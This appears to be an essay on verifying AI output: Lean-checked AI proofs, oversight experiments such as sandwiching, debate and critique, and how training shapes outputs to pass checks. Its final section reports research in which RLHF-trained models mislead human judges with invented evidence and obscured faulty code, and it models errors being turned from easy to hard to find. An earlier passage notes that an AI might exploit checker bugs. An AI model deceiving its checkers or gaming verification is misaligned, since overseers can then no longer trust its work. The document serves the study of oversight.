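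Some results had been checked more thoroughly than others. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer report in *On mass-produced math* (2026) that 42 percent of the results came with a complete proof in Lean, the proof assistant that most of this work uses. Four days after the release, nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. OpenAI warned that some of the other results "could have issues" (*OpenAI Math Collection*, 2026). Besides the three withdrawals, 14 proofs had needed repairs, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research mathematics. These counts are a minimum, because some of the uncorrected manuscripts may still be unread.

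If 42 percent of the 372 results had Lean proofs, about 216 did not. At First Proof's rate of 12 hours per solution, checking those would take about 2,650 expert hours, the equivalent of five or six more two-day meetings. The real figure is probably much higher, because OpenAI's papers can be far longer than First Proof's 12 pages. Some also rely on other papers in the release. For example, one 62-page paper answers a version of Hilbert's tenth problem: whether any program can always tell if an equation has a solution in fractions. Its proof uses new results from two other papers, so a referee would have to check those as well.

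Nearly eight weeks later, *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?* (Pagel, 2026) described much the same situation. Just under half of the results had Lean proofs, and few people, if any, fully understood them.

One of the strongest results was an important step towards the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns where the zeta function, a function closely tied to the prime numbers, equals zero. Refereeing the 199-page paper would take five weeks of full-time work at an hour of expert time per page, roughly First Proof's rate for a solution of the maximum length. But the paper also has a Lean proof, and another person has replicated the Lean check. Someone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true can instead read its nine-line formal statement and the definitions behind it.

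### What people still have to read

In Lean, a proof is a long chain of formal steps. A small program called the kernel accepts the proof only if every step follows from Lean's rules, the axioms, or something the kernel has already checked, so nobody needs to read the steps. But the kernel establishes only that the proof proves the formal statement, and people still have to decide whether that is the statement they wanted.

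Suppose someone submits a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, the theorem that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when a, b and c are positive whole numbers and n is a whole number greater than 2. The reader starts by checking the formal statement. If it allowed a to be zero, it would be false, since 0³ + 1³ = 1³. If it required n to be both greater than 2 and less than 2, it would be true only because no such n exists, and Lean would accept a very short proof.

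The reader then checks the definitions. If the file redefined aⁿ to equal 1 for every a and n, the theorem would mean only that 1 + 1 is not 1. Definitions depend on other definitions, so the reader traces them back to ones that many people have already used and tested. Many of these are in Mathlib, Lean's main shared library of definitions and theorems.

Finally, the reader looks at the axioms, the statements that the proof assumes without proving. Someone could add Fermat's Last Theorem as an axiom and then "prove" it in one line. Lean can list every axiom a theorem depends on, and readers usually expect only three standard ones.

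Rute (2025, *Checking large AI generated projects*) suggests a way to keep this reading short. A program copies the main theorem and the definitions it uses into a separate file, leaving the proofs blank, and people read that file. Other programs then check every proof in the full project and confirm that its theorem and definitions match the ones people read. For an unfamiliar definition, Rute suggests proving extra theorems that would hold only for the intended definition, much as programmers write tests.

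Rute also warns that an AI system might exploit bugs in Lean. Running several independently written checkers makes this less likely to succeed, because the same exploit would have to work on all of them.

Even a famous statement can be hard to formalize correctly. The Riemann hypothesis is that every zero of the zeta function has real part 1/2, apart from the known zeros at the negative even numbers. Mathematicians leave the zeta function undefined at the number 1, but Lean requires it to have a value there. An early formal version of the hypothesis didn't exclude that point. Fukui recounts that the mathematicians Buzzard and Ellenberg noticed the problem. If Lean's arbitrary value had been zero, the formal hypothesis would have been false, regardless of whether the real one is true. David Loeffler and Michael Stoll showed that the value is about −0.98, so the early version avoided this error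 only by luck. The current version excludes the point.

Readers also have to look for extra assumptions in the theorem's statement. Fukui, a psychiatrist, submitted a 60-page paper to a journal claiming that no 3 × 3 magic square consists of nine different square numbers. The reviewer didn't look for the error, because claimed proofs of this problem almost always contain one that is hard to find. The reviewer recommended using AI coding agents to write the proof in Lean, and Fukui spent the following months doing so.

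Lean accepted large parts of the argument, but one step failed. The paper had shown that certain formulas were not squares of other formulas, but it needed to show that their values were never square numbers. For example, t² + 1 is not the square of another formula, but its value at t = 0 is 1, which is a square number. Fukui could still get Lean to accept the theorem by adding the missing claim to the statement as an assumption. Someone who knew that Lean had accepted the proof but hadn't read the statement could have thought the problem was solved.

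The reviewer reached the correct verdict with almost no effort, but predicted it from earlier failures and would have given a correct proof the same verdict. The formal check took months and found exactly where the argument failed.

### Fermat's Last Theorem and the Riemann hypothesis

Refereeing caught a critical gap in Andrew Wiles's original proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Wiles presented the proof in June 1993, and a reviewer's question exposed the gap two months into an intensive check by several mathematicians. Wiles spent a year repairing it, partly with Richard Taylor, and published the corrected proof in May 1995. Few papers get that much attention from the best experts in their field.

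In 2024, mathematicians began writing the proof in Lean, which they expected to take years. In September 2026, Anthropic published a complete version that its AI system Claude had produced in 11 days, largely on its own. It has 13 million lines, more than five times the size of Mathlib, and uses 29,500 intermediate theorems. The proof uses only the three standard axioms, and a separate program confirmed that its statement matches the one in Mathlib.

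Claude was following a known proof, so the theorem was already known to be true, but formal checking now took less effort. Flyspeck had taken 11 years, and most proofs would never have justified that effort. Anthropic quotes Kevin Buzzard, who leads the 2024 project, as saying that such techniques could lighten referees' work and make it possible to check AI-written mathematics rigorously. He describes the current way of checking it as "typically an extremely costly human-led process".

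On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with Claude, with no known proof to follow. It consisted of a four-page note and 17 million lines of Lean in 175,187 files. Dozens of people rebuilt the proof on their own computers. One of them, the number theorist Andrew Sutherland, compiled every file, listed the axioms and ran an independently written checker. The next day, the organisation that develops Lean and the one that supports Mathlib jointly certified both the statement and the proof.

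The certification followed the steps above. Two independent tools compared the theorem with Mathlib's statement of the Riemann hypothesis, and several checkers then accepted the proof. Two of these checkers have been formally proved unable to accept a false proof. *From Proof Construction to Independent Checking* (2026) describes repeating the check with a shorter version of the proof on a different type of processor. The repeat check also compared the statements first, then audited the axioms, then ran the checkers.

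Another audit, *Does a Trivially True Predicate Invalidate a Kernel-Checked Proof?* (2026), also traced which definitions the theorem depends on. A strange definition inside a proof can't make the result false if the final statement doesn't use it and the kernel has checked every step. This is why people can leave nearly all of the 17 million lines unread.

The one-day turnaround excludes the hours that people had already spent on the statement. Loeffler and Stoll described Mathlib's formal version of the Riemann hypothesis in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025), which a journal accepted 109 days after submission. So the slow human review had taken place more than a year before the proof existed. This is the kind of preparation Wei recommends, since a program can now reject any number of failed proofs of the hypothesis without taking more of the experts' time.

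In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom test AI systems on 68 open problems. Each answer must be a Lean proof, which a computer can check, so the test needs no panel of referees. The best of five systems solved 3 percent of the problems on a budget of $300 each. That score can't be compared directly with First Proof's scores, because mathematicians had already solved First Proof's problems, but it shows that a problem can be hard to solve even when its solution is easy to check.

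For these formal proofs, the time people spend reading no longer depends on the proof's length. A rewritten proof of the Riemann hypothesis, about 150 times shorter than the original, appeared on 25 November. It proves the same five theorems, so someone checking only whether they are true reads the same statements either way.

### Whether checking is enough

In 1979, Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued that people gain confidence in a theorem through a social process, in which mathematicians read the proof, doubt it, simplify it, teach it and use it, rather than from a formal derivation. They concluded that formal verification could never do for software what proofs do for mathematics. William Thurston later argued that mathematicians mainly want understanding, and that formal checks aren't the main reason their results are reliable.

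The proof of the Riemann hypothesis supports part of this objection. Alpöge hadn't yet mastered all the mathematics around the argument when he released it. He estimates that a human-readable version would exceed 250,000 pages, and Pagel writes that nobody has read the Lean version in full. Mathematicians therefore know that the hypothesis is true but can't yet use most of the new ideas in its proof on other problems. Three days after the certification, three mathematicians proposed a collaborative project to produce, among other things, a human-readable proof.

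Fukui replies that acceptance is still social, but people now argue over the formal statement before the proof arrives and try to understand the proof after they know it is correct. The old process also had no reliable way to end a dispute. In 2012, Shinichi Mochizuki posted a claimed proof of the abc conjecture, a famous problem about whole numbers. Two mathematicians reported in 2018 that it had a gap they thought would be hard to repair, and Mochizuki disagreed. His own institute's journal published the proof in 2021, after a committee that didn't include him decided to accept it. Most mathematicians still don't accept the proof.

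The objection and the reply partly concern different standards for verifying a proof. The formal check is enough for someone who needs to know whether the Riemann hypothesis is true, but applying the proof's methods to another problem requires understanding them, and nobody knows how long that will take. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a proof, requires publication, a two-year wait and general acceptance, so checking the proof to its standard takes at least two years.

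De Millo, Lipton and Perlis have a stronger case on software, which was their target. A famous theorem can have a statement of a few lines that experts agreed on long ago. A large program has no such statement until somebody laboriously writes one, as Wentworth pointed out. People would then have to check a long and unfamiliar specification, because even a perfect proof that the program meets the specification wouldn't reveal a mistake in the specification itself.

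### Where no such checker exists

Much of mathematics is also harder to check this way than the Riemann hypothesis was. In most papers, mathematicians choose their own statements, so nobody has vetted the formal versions in advance. Fukui recommends more scrutiny when the same person writes both the statement and the proof.

Some mathematical questions have no exact statement. Problem 9 in First Proof's second batch was to find a "combinatorial interpretation" of certain numbers, meaning a natural collection of objects that the numbers count. Three AI systems gave correct but different answers. The referees called two of the answers slightly unnatural and preferred the third. Lean could confirm that each formula gives the right numbers, but only people could judge whether it was a good interpretation.

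Writing the definitions is a large part of the difficulty of formalising science. Tyler Josephson's group was preparing to formalise scientific work on a large scale. In reply to Rute, he pointed out that this needs many definitions that Mathlib doesn't have, in fields whose literature is less precise than mathematics. A proof could then be valid for a formal model that doesn't match the physical system.

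Medicine, psychology and the social sciences have no equivalent of the kernel, because their claims depend on data and measurement as well as on argument. Fukui's closest substitute is a program that reruns a published analysis on open data. In a drug trial, it can catch an arithmetic mistake, but not whether the staff measured the patients' blood pressure correctly or whether a doctor was right to leave someone out.

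## How much expertise a check needs, and how far assistance replaces it

When no program can check a claim, a person has to, and the people available often know less about the subject than whoever made the claim. METR's contractors took more than twice as long as maintainers to score a small repair, and they agreed with each other much less than the maintainers did. But METR didn't test whether the contractors could have matched the maintainers with more time or an AI system's help.

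### The sandwiching design

Cotra's 2021 *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* proposed a way to test such help. Researchers choose a task at which an AI model is more capable than most people but less so than experts, so its ability is sandwiched between theirs. Bowman and colleagues describe three roles. The non-experts supervise the model but lack some skill or knowledge they would need to judge its work unaided. The model has most of the knowledge the task requires but doesn't reliably use it the way people want. The experts can judge the work well but take no part until the end.

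In one example, people with no medical training try to get a language model to give only sound medical advice, without asking a clinician or reading medical literature. They might ask each question in several ways and keep only the answers that stay the same. Once these non-experts are satisfied, clinicians score the model's advice and compare it with the advice it gives when clinicians supervise it.

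That sequence is the inner loop. In the outer loop, researchers revise the supervision method and repeat the test until they can say whether any version works and how harmful its failures are. They want a method that works the first time non-experts use it, without an expert to correct them, because no human experts will be available for a system that is more capable than everyone.

The design also gives a measure of how much expertise a method replaces:

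share of the gap closed = (assisted − unaided) / (expert − unaided)

Each term is the share of correct verdicts. The measure depends on the experts being right. If they overlook the same flaws as the non-experts, the method will look better than it is.

### The 2022 experiment

Bowman and colleagues were the first to try the design. They hired ten people, five to answer specialised exam questions and five to answer the questions about short stories under a five-minute limit. Each person could chat with an AI assistant for one set of 100 questions and worked alone on another. The table adds the share of the gap closed to their published results:

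| | Exam questions | Story questions |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, best method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Experts, from earlier publications | 90% | 93.5% |
| Share of the gap closed | 55% | 63% |

The expert figure for the exam questions is a guess at how well a committee of specialists would do, so the 55 percent is rough.

The experiment simplified the full design by letting participants talk to the model but not retrain it, and by replacing the experts with an answer key. Participants also saw the right answer after each question, which real overseers wouldn't. Bowman and colleagues excluded the best participant in each group because these two beat the model without its help, scoring 84 and 89 percent, and so didn't count as non-experts. They acknowledge that excluding these participants made it harder to notice cases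 where assistance fails to help.

Participants said they had cross-examined the model by asking it for facts before asking for an answer, or by restarting the conversation and putting each option to it as a separate true-or-false question. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, went back to the data and found that on the exam questions, people who had more than one exchange with the model were less likely to be right. They suspect that much of the benefit came from the simpler strategy of answering when you know and otherwise accepting what the model says.

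The numbers are consistent with this. If people know the answers to 43 of 100 questions and guess among four options on the rest, they get about 57 right. If they instead defer on the rest to a model that is right 57 percent of the time, as this one was when asked directly, they get about 75 or 76 right. That almost exactly matches the measured result without assuming any cross-examination. It isn't proof, since harder questions probably also led to longer conversations. But if Recchia and colleagues are right, the participants were mostly pooling their knowledge with the model's, and the advantage will disappear once models know everything the participants know.

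### Half an hour of searching

GPQA, a set of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry that Rein and colleagues published in 2023, is best known as a test of AI systems, but it also measured how well people answer the questions. People with expertise in other fields searched the web for more than 30 minutes per question on average and got 34 percent right, compared with the 25 percent expected from guessing among the four options. Experts in the question's field got 65 percent right, or 74 percent after discounting clear mistakes that they recognised in hindsight.

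Half an hour of work by a clever non-expert therefore closed less than a quarter of the gap between guessing and expertise. Some non-experts might have reached the experts' level with a week of study, but only by acquiring the expertise themselves. The question writers aimed for questions that a web search wouldn't answer, so these figures describe the difficult end of the range. The experts scored only 65 percent, which means they disagreed with the answer another expert in their field had written on about a third of the questions, so some of the reference answers may be wrong.

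### When experience doesn't help

Experience is a common but sometimes poor measure of expertise. In a study published in 2013, 30 developers were hired to review a small web application, and the more experienced ones weren't necessarily more accurate. None found all seven of the known security flaws. Developers who reported more real flaws also tended to report more false ones, so some of their apparent skill may have been a greater willingness to report possible flaws.

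Reviewers miss some flaws because they aren't looking for them, even though this can look like a lack of expertise. In *Less is More* (2022), about 150 developers reviewed code with two security flaws. Among those given no special instructions, 3 percent found one flaw and 21 percent found the other. Among those told to focus on security, some of whom also had a checklist, the figures were about 46 and 62 percent. One participant explained that they had been "optimizing for code structure/readability/architecture instead of security".

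An instruction like that takes a minute to write and doesn't teach developers anything about security, yet it made a larger difference than most of the assistance researchers have tested. Even so, more than a third of the developers who knew they should look for security problems missed the easier flaw. In a separate experiment, 60 developers couldn't find a different kind of flaw even after being warned that it was there. More time might have helped some of them, but others probably didn't know what such a flaw looks like.

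For some judgements, nobody has useful expertise. In an A/B test, a company shows two versions of a product to different users to find out which does better. *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026) reports that fifteen practitioners with at least two years' experience of running such tests predicted the results of 50 of them with 48.5 percent accuracy, no better than chance. Their majority vote was right on 24 of the 50, and the predictions they felt most confident about were right 49.3 percent of the time. A sandwiching experiment on this task would have no gap between experts and non-experts to close. A company that wants to know whether a redesign works has to run the test and wait for the result.

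The value of a more capable checker also varies when the checkers are AI systems. In *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026), stronger checkers were better at spotting wrong answers to trivia questions, where the checker needs facts that the first model lacks. On exam questions and school mathematics, a checker's strength was not significantly related to how well it spotted wrong answers. On the exam questions, a model of the same size from a different family did as well as a much stronger one, presumably because its mistakes differed from the first model's. That suggests organisations could sometimes improve a check by choosing someone with a different background instead of someone more senior, though nobody has shown that the result carries over to people.

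### Debate

In a debate, two experts argue for opposite answers before a non-expert judge. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) tested this with people in every role, including 12 members of a university debating team. The questions were again about short stories, which the judges couldn't read. They saw only the debaters' arguments and short quotations that the software had confirmed were genuine.

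The comparison was with what Michael and colleagues call consultancy, where a single expert argues for the right answer half the time and the wrong one otherwise. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, ran a similar experiment with AI systems as the experts. These are the human judges' scores:

| | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|
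| Michael and colleagues, human experts | 74% | 84% |
| Michael and colleagues, AI experts | 80% | 78% |
| Khan and colleagues, AI experts | 78% | 88% |

Michael and colleagues estimate that someone who had read the story would get about 92.5 percent of the questions right. The judges started at 50 percent, so debate between people closed 80 percent of the gap and consultancy closed 56 percent. When GPT-4 was the debater, it quoted too little and repeated itself, and debate gave no advantage. The later experiment used newer models and selected the most persuasive of 16 candidate arguments each time. Its judges got 60 percent right without help, and people who have read the story get at least 89 percent. Debate therefore closed 70 percent of the gap if those readers would score 100 percent, and 97 percent of it if they would score 89.

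Michael and colleagues also charged their judges for time. A judge's score was

log₂(p) − 0.05t

where p is the probability the judge gave to the right answer and t is the number of times the judge asked for another round. A judge who answers "50 percent" at once scores −1. Debates averaged −0.89, but consultancies with human experts averaged −1.24, which is worse than not listening at all. Suppose a judge is right 74 percent of the time and always states 74 percent confidence. That judge averages −0.83, or about −1.03 after paying for four rounds. The actual judges did worse than that because they were often confident when they were wrong.

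Penalizing judges for time may also have made them hurry. In a third of the wrong verdicts in debates, the judge had stopped after one round or immediately after changing their mind, which left the debaters no chance to reply. Judges also varied in skill. The top two decided 36 debates between them and got every one right, although they knew no more about the stories than the other judges.

In Khan and colleagues' study, judges who only read a finished debate transcript were as accurate as judges who could question the debaters after each round. This is convenient because a transcript of at most 900 words takes a few minutes to read, and the judge doesn't need to be present for the debate.

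Judges' confidence was more useful in Khan and colleagues' experiment than in Bowman and colleagues'. Judges were at least 75 percent confident on 65 percent of the questions, and 94 percent of those verdicts were right. Out of 100 questions, accepting every verdict would leave 12 errors. Accepting only the confident ones would leave about 4 errors, but an expert would have to settle the other 35 questions. Confidence was less informative in Michael and colleagues' debates, where verdicts with at least 95 percent confidence were right only 88 percent of the time.

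The main weakness of both experiments is that they count having read a story as expertise. The judges, who hadn't read it, could have caught up in 15 to 30 minutes, so debate saved perhaps a quarter of an hour per question. A surgeon's advantage over a layperson takes years to build, and much of it can't be quoted from a page. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that future systems may differ from their overseers in reasoning ability as well as in access to information, and that without verified quotations a dishonest debater could invent a whole alternative story.

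Judges in the experiments above also had no opinion beforehand. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) tested debate on claims about COVID-19, with judges who held either mainstream or sceptical views. Both groups reached more accurate verdicts after debate than after consultancy. Mainstream judges who began with the wrong answer and kept it still became more confident after debate, by 9.9 percent, compared with 20.0 percent after consultancy.

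Critique is a simpler kind of help, in which an AI system lists flaws and a person decides which are real. In OpenAI's experiments, critiques helped people find more flaws in summaries but hardly improved their verdicts on code. People can easily find more flaws without reaching better verdicts, because a second flaw doesn't change the verdict of a reviewer who was already going to reject the work.

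### Confirmation bias

Most real checkers know the AI system's answer before they start checking. Recchia and colleagues tested checking under this condition, using two-choice questions on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. They chose the questions so that the AI was right on exactly three in four, and told participants that it was right most of the time.

In the first study, 192 people answered four questions each, talked to a chatbot for as long as they liked, and answered again. They spent a median of about 7 minutes per question. Their accuracy rose from about 55 percent to 71 percent, but simply accepting the chatbot's direct answers would have given 75 percent. Half the participants had also read AI-written arguments for both answers, a kind of one-round debate. They did no better overall, but they were more often right on the questions that the chatbot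 got wrong.

The second study gave people more time and better sources. Recchia and colleagues hired 106 freelancers, showed them an AI system's answer to each of 48 questions, and asked them to research it online for about 20 minutes. Half also received an AI-written list of things to look up. Their verdicts were right 73 percent of the time with the list and 74 percent without it, no more accurate than if everyone had accepted the AI's answers unread. The roughly 5,000 checks took about 1,700 hours in total.

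The checks may still have caught some wrong answers. Suppose 75 percent of the answers are right, and a checker rejects 30 percent of the wrong ones and 11 percent of the right ones. The checker's accuracy is then about 74 percent (0.75 × 0.89 + 0.25 × 0.30), almost the same as the 75 percent from accepting everything. A hospital might still want such a check if a wrong answer could kill a patient and a false alarm only meant asking a second doctor. This is another reason to report the two rejection rates separately.

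More worryingly, participants were more confident in the AI's answer after their research than before, even when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues think people trusted the conclusion more whenever they confirmed any of the claims leading up to it. For example, if an answer about contract law makes five claims and only the fifth is false, a checker who confirms the other four would be reassured, even though the conclusion depends on the fifth. The AI-written lists of suggested questions should have directed people to such claims, but specialists judged only about 40 percent of them likely to help.

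Another ten people answered the same questions by searching the web without seeing the AI's answer. They averaged 73 percent, the same as the others, but their scores varied much more. Two scored 90 and 88 percent, higher than any of the 106 people in the main study, and two scored 50 and 58 percent. Seeing the AI's answer first may lower the best checkers' scores and raise the worst checkers' scores, but ten people are too few to show this, and it is worth testing with a larger group. If it is true, an organisation with good checkers should have them form their own view before seeing the AI's answer, even though checking then takes nearly as long as doing the work.

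### Asking non-experts easier questions

Another approach collects people's judgement before the AI does the work, when mistakes are easier to fix. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (Zhou, Xi and colleagues, 2026) tested this on people who want a website but can't write a professional specification for one. The system breaks the project into a tree of small decisions and asks the user to choose or rank options for each, or to say they don't care or don't know. It then updates the rest of the tree and finally writes the specification.

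Zhou and colleagues scored each specification by the share of the user's intended requirements that it met. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, specifications scored 0.36 after an ordinary chat and 0.55 with the method, a gain of 54 percent. That figure overstates the benefit, because the ordinary chat did worse than no conversation at all, which scored 0.46. The gain over no conversation was 19 percent. It was under 4 percent with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 39 percent with GPT-5.

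In most of the tests, the users were AI simulations with a complete list of requirements, and another AI system did the scoring. Real people often don't know what they want until they see it. The method also doesn't check the finished website. But a clear specification should make that check easier, because the checker can go through the requirements one at a time. Many of them, such as whether users can log in with an email address, take no expertise to confirm.

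### Experts who can only rule answers out

Some outputs span so many fields that no single expert can confirm them. An expert may still be able to rule out some answers. For example, a heart specialist may be unable to diagnose a patient but be sure that the problem isn't heart disease. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows how to estimate an AI system's accuracy from such partial judgements.

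Suppose each case has four possible diagnoses, with one specialist for each. For every case, researchers pick a specialist at random and ask only whether the diagnosis is the one in that person's field. If the specialist says no, that rules out one of the three wrong diagnoses, each with equal chance. In those cases, an AI system's wrong answers will match the ruled-out diagnosis a third of the time. If 6.7 percent of all its answers in those cases match the ruled-out diagnosis, its error rate is about three times that, or 20 percent.

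The price is that each partial judgement carries less information, so researchers need more of them. For K options and an AI system with accuracy A, matching the precision of one full answer takes

1 + (K − 2)/A

partial ones. With four options and 80 percent accuracy, that is 3.5. If ruling out a diagnosis takes 5 minutes and finding the right one takes an hour, the partial judgements take 17.5 minutes in total and save more than two thirds of the time. With ten options the number rises to 11, and most of the saving is gone.

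These savings apply to measuring a system's average accuracy. The estimate doesn't show which of the unchallenged answers are wrong, so a doctor deciding whether to treat a particular patient learns only what the specialist has ruled out for that patient. The method also requires a list of possible answers that includes the right one, and open-ended research has no such list.

### Sending fewer outputs to experts

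Even if assistance can't replace experts, it might reduce how much they have to read. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (Nie, Ye and colleagues, 2026) considers AI systems that attempt hard mathematical problems, where most attempts fail. The goal is a filter that rejects as many wrong solutions as possible while losing at most a small share of the right ones, such as 5 percent. People then review whatever passes.

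Let p be the share of solutions that are right, c the share of wrong ones that the filter rejects, and m the share of right ones it rejects by mistake. The average number of solutions that experts must review for each right one they receive is

1 + (1 − p)(1 − c) / (p(1 − m))

Their filter, OSVerify, divides the check into two jobs. One AI system examines a solution in successively smaller pieces and lists everything that might be wrong. Another takes each suspected error separately and decides whether it is real and serious enough to invalidate the solution. The same AI model was much better at judging individual suspected errors than whole solutions, scoring 0.90 and 0.68 respectively at telling right from wrong, where 0.5 is chance. This supports Leike's claim that confirming a reported bug is easier than finding one, at least for AI checkers.

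On research-level problems, the usual method, in which an AI judge votes several times on each solution, rejected 36 percent of wrong solutions. OSVerify rejected 58 percent, and 62 percent after extra training. If one solution in ten is right and each filter wrongly rejects 5 percent of the right ones, experts would review 10 solutions for each right one they find with no filter, 7.1 with voting, 5.0 with OSVerify and 4.6 with the trained version. At twelve expert hours per solution, roughly First Proof's rate, finding a right solution would take 85 hours with voting and 60 with OSVerify.

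Across all the tests, OSVerify reduced the number of wrong solutions left for review by 46 percent compared with voting, and by 57 percent with the extra training. Experts would probably save a smaller share of their time, because the filter removes the solutions whose errors are easiest to establish, many of which a specialist might have rejected in minutes. The wrong solutions that remain are more likely to contain a subtle error that takes days to find. Nie and colleagues counted solutions but did not measure review time. They also set the filter's strictness using problems with known answers, so a team working on open problems would first need experts to check a sample of solutions.

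The filter found mistakes in each of 11 OpenAI preprints. It also helped another AI system prove three open conjectures in the Langlands programme, a large area of research connecting number theory with other fields, and experts confirmed the proofs.

Ahuja (2026), in *The Checking Problem*, looked for similar savings in routine financial work, such as extracting terms from fund documents and reconciling accounts. In the simplest set-up, the AI system gave only its results, with no sign of which were doubtful, so Ahuja calculates that a reviewer had to check all of them. In the second, the system also cited its source for each result and stated how confident it was. Reviewers could then start with the results with the lowest stated confidence and stop at a threshold, which cut the required review to 49 percent.

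Ahuja set the threshold using half of the cases and then applied it to the other half, as a firm would after a trial period. The aim was to leave errors in no more than 1 percent of results, and the threshold achieved this in 17 of 20 combinations of task and model. A third set-up, in which the system also rechecked its own work, reduced the review to 44 percent, but it took more than twice as long to run as the first and met the target in only 16 of the 20 combinations.

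The baseline of reviewing 100 percent of results is probably too high. In the simplest set-up, 3.8 percent of results were wrong on average, so a firm that reviewed a random 74 percent and corrected every error it found would leave errors in about 1 percent. Compared with that 74 percent baseline, citations and confidence reduced the amount of review by about a third instead of half. The stated confidence was also only slightly informative, with an average score of 0.63, where 0.5 is chance. When the systems summarised long documents, the score was 0.52.

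Ahuja's figures are also counts of results, and no human reviewers took part. If the low-confidence results take twice as long to check as the others, 49 percent of the results would take 66 percent of the checking time. But a citation should make each check faster, because the reviewer can turn straight to the right passage. A firm could measure both effects by timing its reviewers with and without the citations.

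### Time and expertise together

A full cost surface would give the share of correct verdicts for every combination of checking time and expertise. None of these experiments measured one, though several varied one of the two and recorded something about the other:

| Measurement | Expertise | Checking time |
|---|---|---|
| METR's small repairs | Maintainers and contractors | Recorded but not controlled |
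| *BMJ* reviewers | With and without training | Recorded as an average |
| GPQA | Experts and skilled non-experts | Chosen by each person |
| Bowman and colleagues | Non-experts, with published expert scores | One five-minute limit |
| Recchia and colleagues, second study | Mixed, with experience recorded | Before and after about 20 minutes of research |

Recchia and colleagues came closest to measuring how much expertise a check needs. They recorded each freelancer's beliefs at the start, after reading the AI's answer and after doing their own research, and asked about experience in medicine, law and invented languages. None of the three significantly predicted how much probability people gave to the right answer. But the freelancers weren't recruited as specialists, so a practising surgeon might still have done much better on the surgery questions.

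A study that varies only checking time or only expertise can miss a large gain that comes from combining the two. Suppose novices judge 60 percent of outputs correctly after 10 minutes and 65 percent after two hours, while specialists go from 65 to 90 percent. Researchers who stopped everyone at 10 minutes would conclude that expertise hardly matters, and those who tested only novices would conclude that time hardly matters. An organisation that followed the first conclusion would hire novices where it needs specialists, and one that followed the second would give its specialists too little time.

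Measuring the surface would be expensive but feasible. Researchers could take 100 outputs with known errors and have five novices, five generalists and five specialists check each one for two hours, asking for a verdict after 10 minutes, after 30 minutes and at the end. That comes to 3,000 hours, less than twice what Recchia and colleagues' second study took. Some checkers should give only a final verdict, since giving an early one might make people reluctant to change their minds.

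## What happens when outputs are shaped to pass the check

Even a full set of measurements of verification time and expertise would describe only the outputs that researchers used to make them. Most timings so far come from work that nobody had optimised to pass its checks. Fagan's programmers wanted their code to pass inspection, but they didn't write thousands of versions and learn from the ones the inspectors approved.

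AI training can work much like that. A model makes many attempts, a checker scores them, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. When the checker misses an error, training rewards the output that contains it.

### How approval changes the mix of errors

Suppose an AI system writes 1,000 drafts. Of these, 100 contain an error that takes 5 minutes on average to find, and another 100 contain one that takes 60 minutes on average. Someone checks each draft for 10 minutes and approves it if they find nothing. If Koopman's law holds, they find 86 percent of the 5-minute errors and 15 percent of the 60-minute ones.

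Training on these verdicts puts far more pressure on the quick errors. Repairing one raises a draft's chance of approval by 86 percentage points, but repairing a slow one raises it by only 15. Turning a quick error into a slow one raises it by 71 points, most of the reward for a real repair. The table compares two possible results of training:

| | Before training | 90 quick errors repaired | 90 quick errors turned into slow ones |
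|---|---|---|---|
| Quick errors | 100 | 10 | 10 |
| Slow errors | 100 | 100 | 190 |
| Errors found in 10 minutes | 102 | 24 | 38 |
| Escaped errors | 98 | 86 | 162 |
| Drafts approved | 89.8% | 97.6% | 96.2% |

In the middle column, the AI makes 45 percent fewer errors, but only 12 percent fewer get past the check. Finding half of the errors takes a 36-minute check, up from just under 10 minutes. In the last column, the AI makes as many errors as before, and far more get past the check. The approval rate rises by a similar amount in both cases, so a company that tracked only approvals couldn't tell which had happened.

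A longer check during training would help, because in two hours the checker would also find 86 percent of the slow errors, and training would then strongly discourage them. This fits Christiano's view that good work becomes the easier way to pass once a check is long enough. But a two-hour check would still miss errors that take days to find.

### Training on human approval

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, looked for such a change with human judges. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, usually trains one model to imitate people's ratings, then trains another to produce outputs that the first scores highly.

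One task was to answer questions about long passages and argue for the answer, and the other was to write short programs. Judges had 3 minutes for each answer, with the passage in front of them, and 10 minutes for each program, which they could run. They didn't know whether an output came from before or after the training. These are the shares of wrong outputs they accepted, on questions that both versions of the model got wrong:

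| Task and source of the training scores | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Passages, scores based on judgements of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Passages, scores based on general chatbot ratings | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, scores based on two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models hardly became more accurate at either task. They defended wrong answers with more consistent arguments and more convincing invented evidence, and they wrote faulty programs that were harder to read. When Wen and colleagues instead rewarded the models only for correct outputs, acceptance of wrong ones rose much less.

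The judges took at least as much care after training as before. They spent an average of 558 seconds on each program from the trained model, compared with 540 before, and wrote slightly more tests. As a rough illustration, under Koopman's law the mean time to find an error would be 7.4 minutes before training and 12.6 after. Judges would then need about 15 minutes per program to match the error rate they originally reached in 9. The experiment used only one time limit per task, so it is also possible that no amount of extra time would be enough.

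These results are now in doubt. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found that the training code cut each passage to roughly a tenth of the average passage length. They estimate that 86 to 88 percent of the questions could not be answered from the shortened text. The scoring model was not given the passage, so it could reward arguments only for sounding right.

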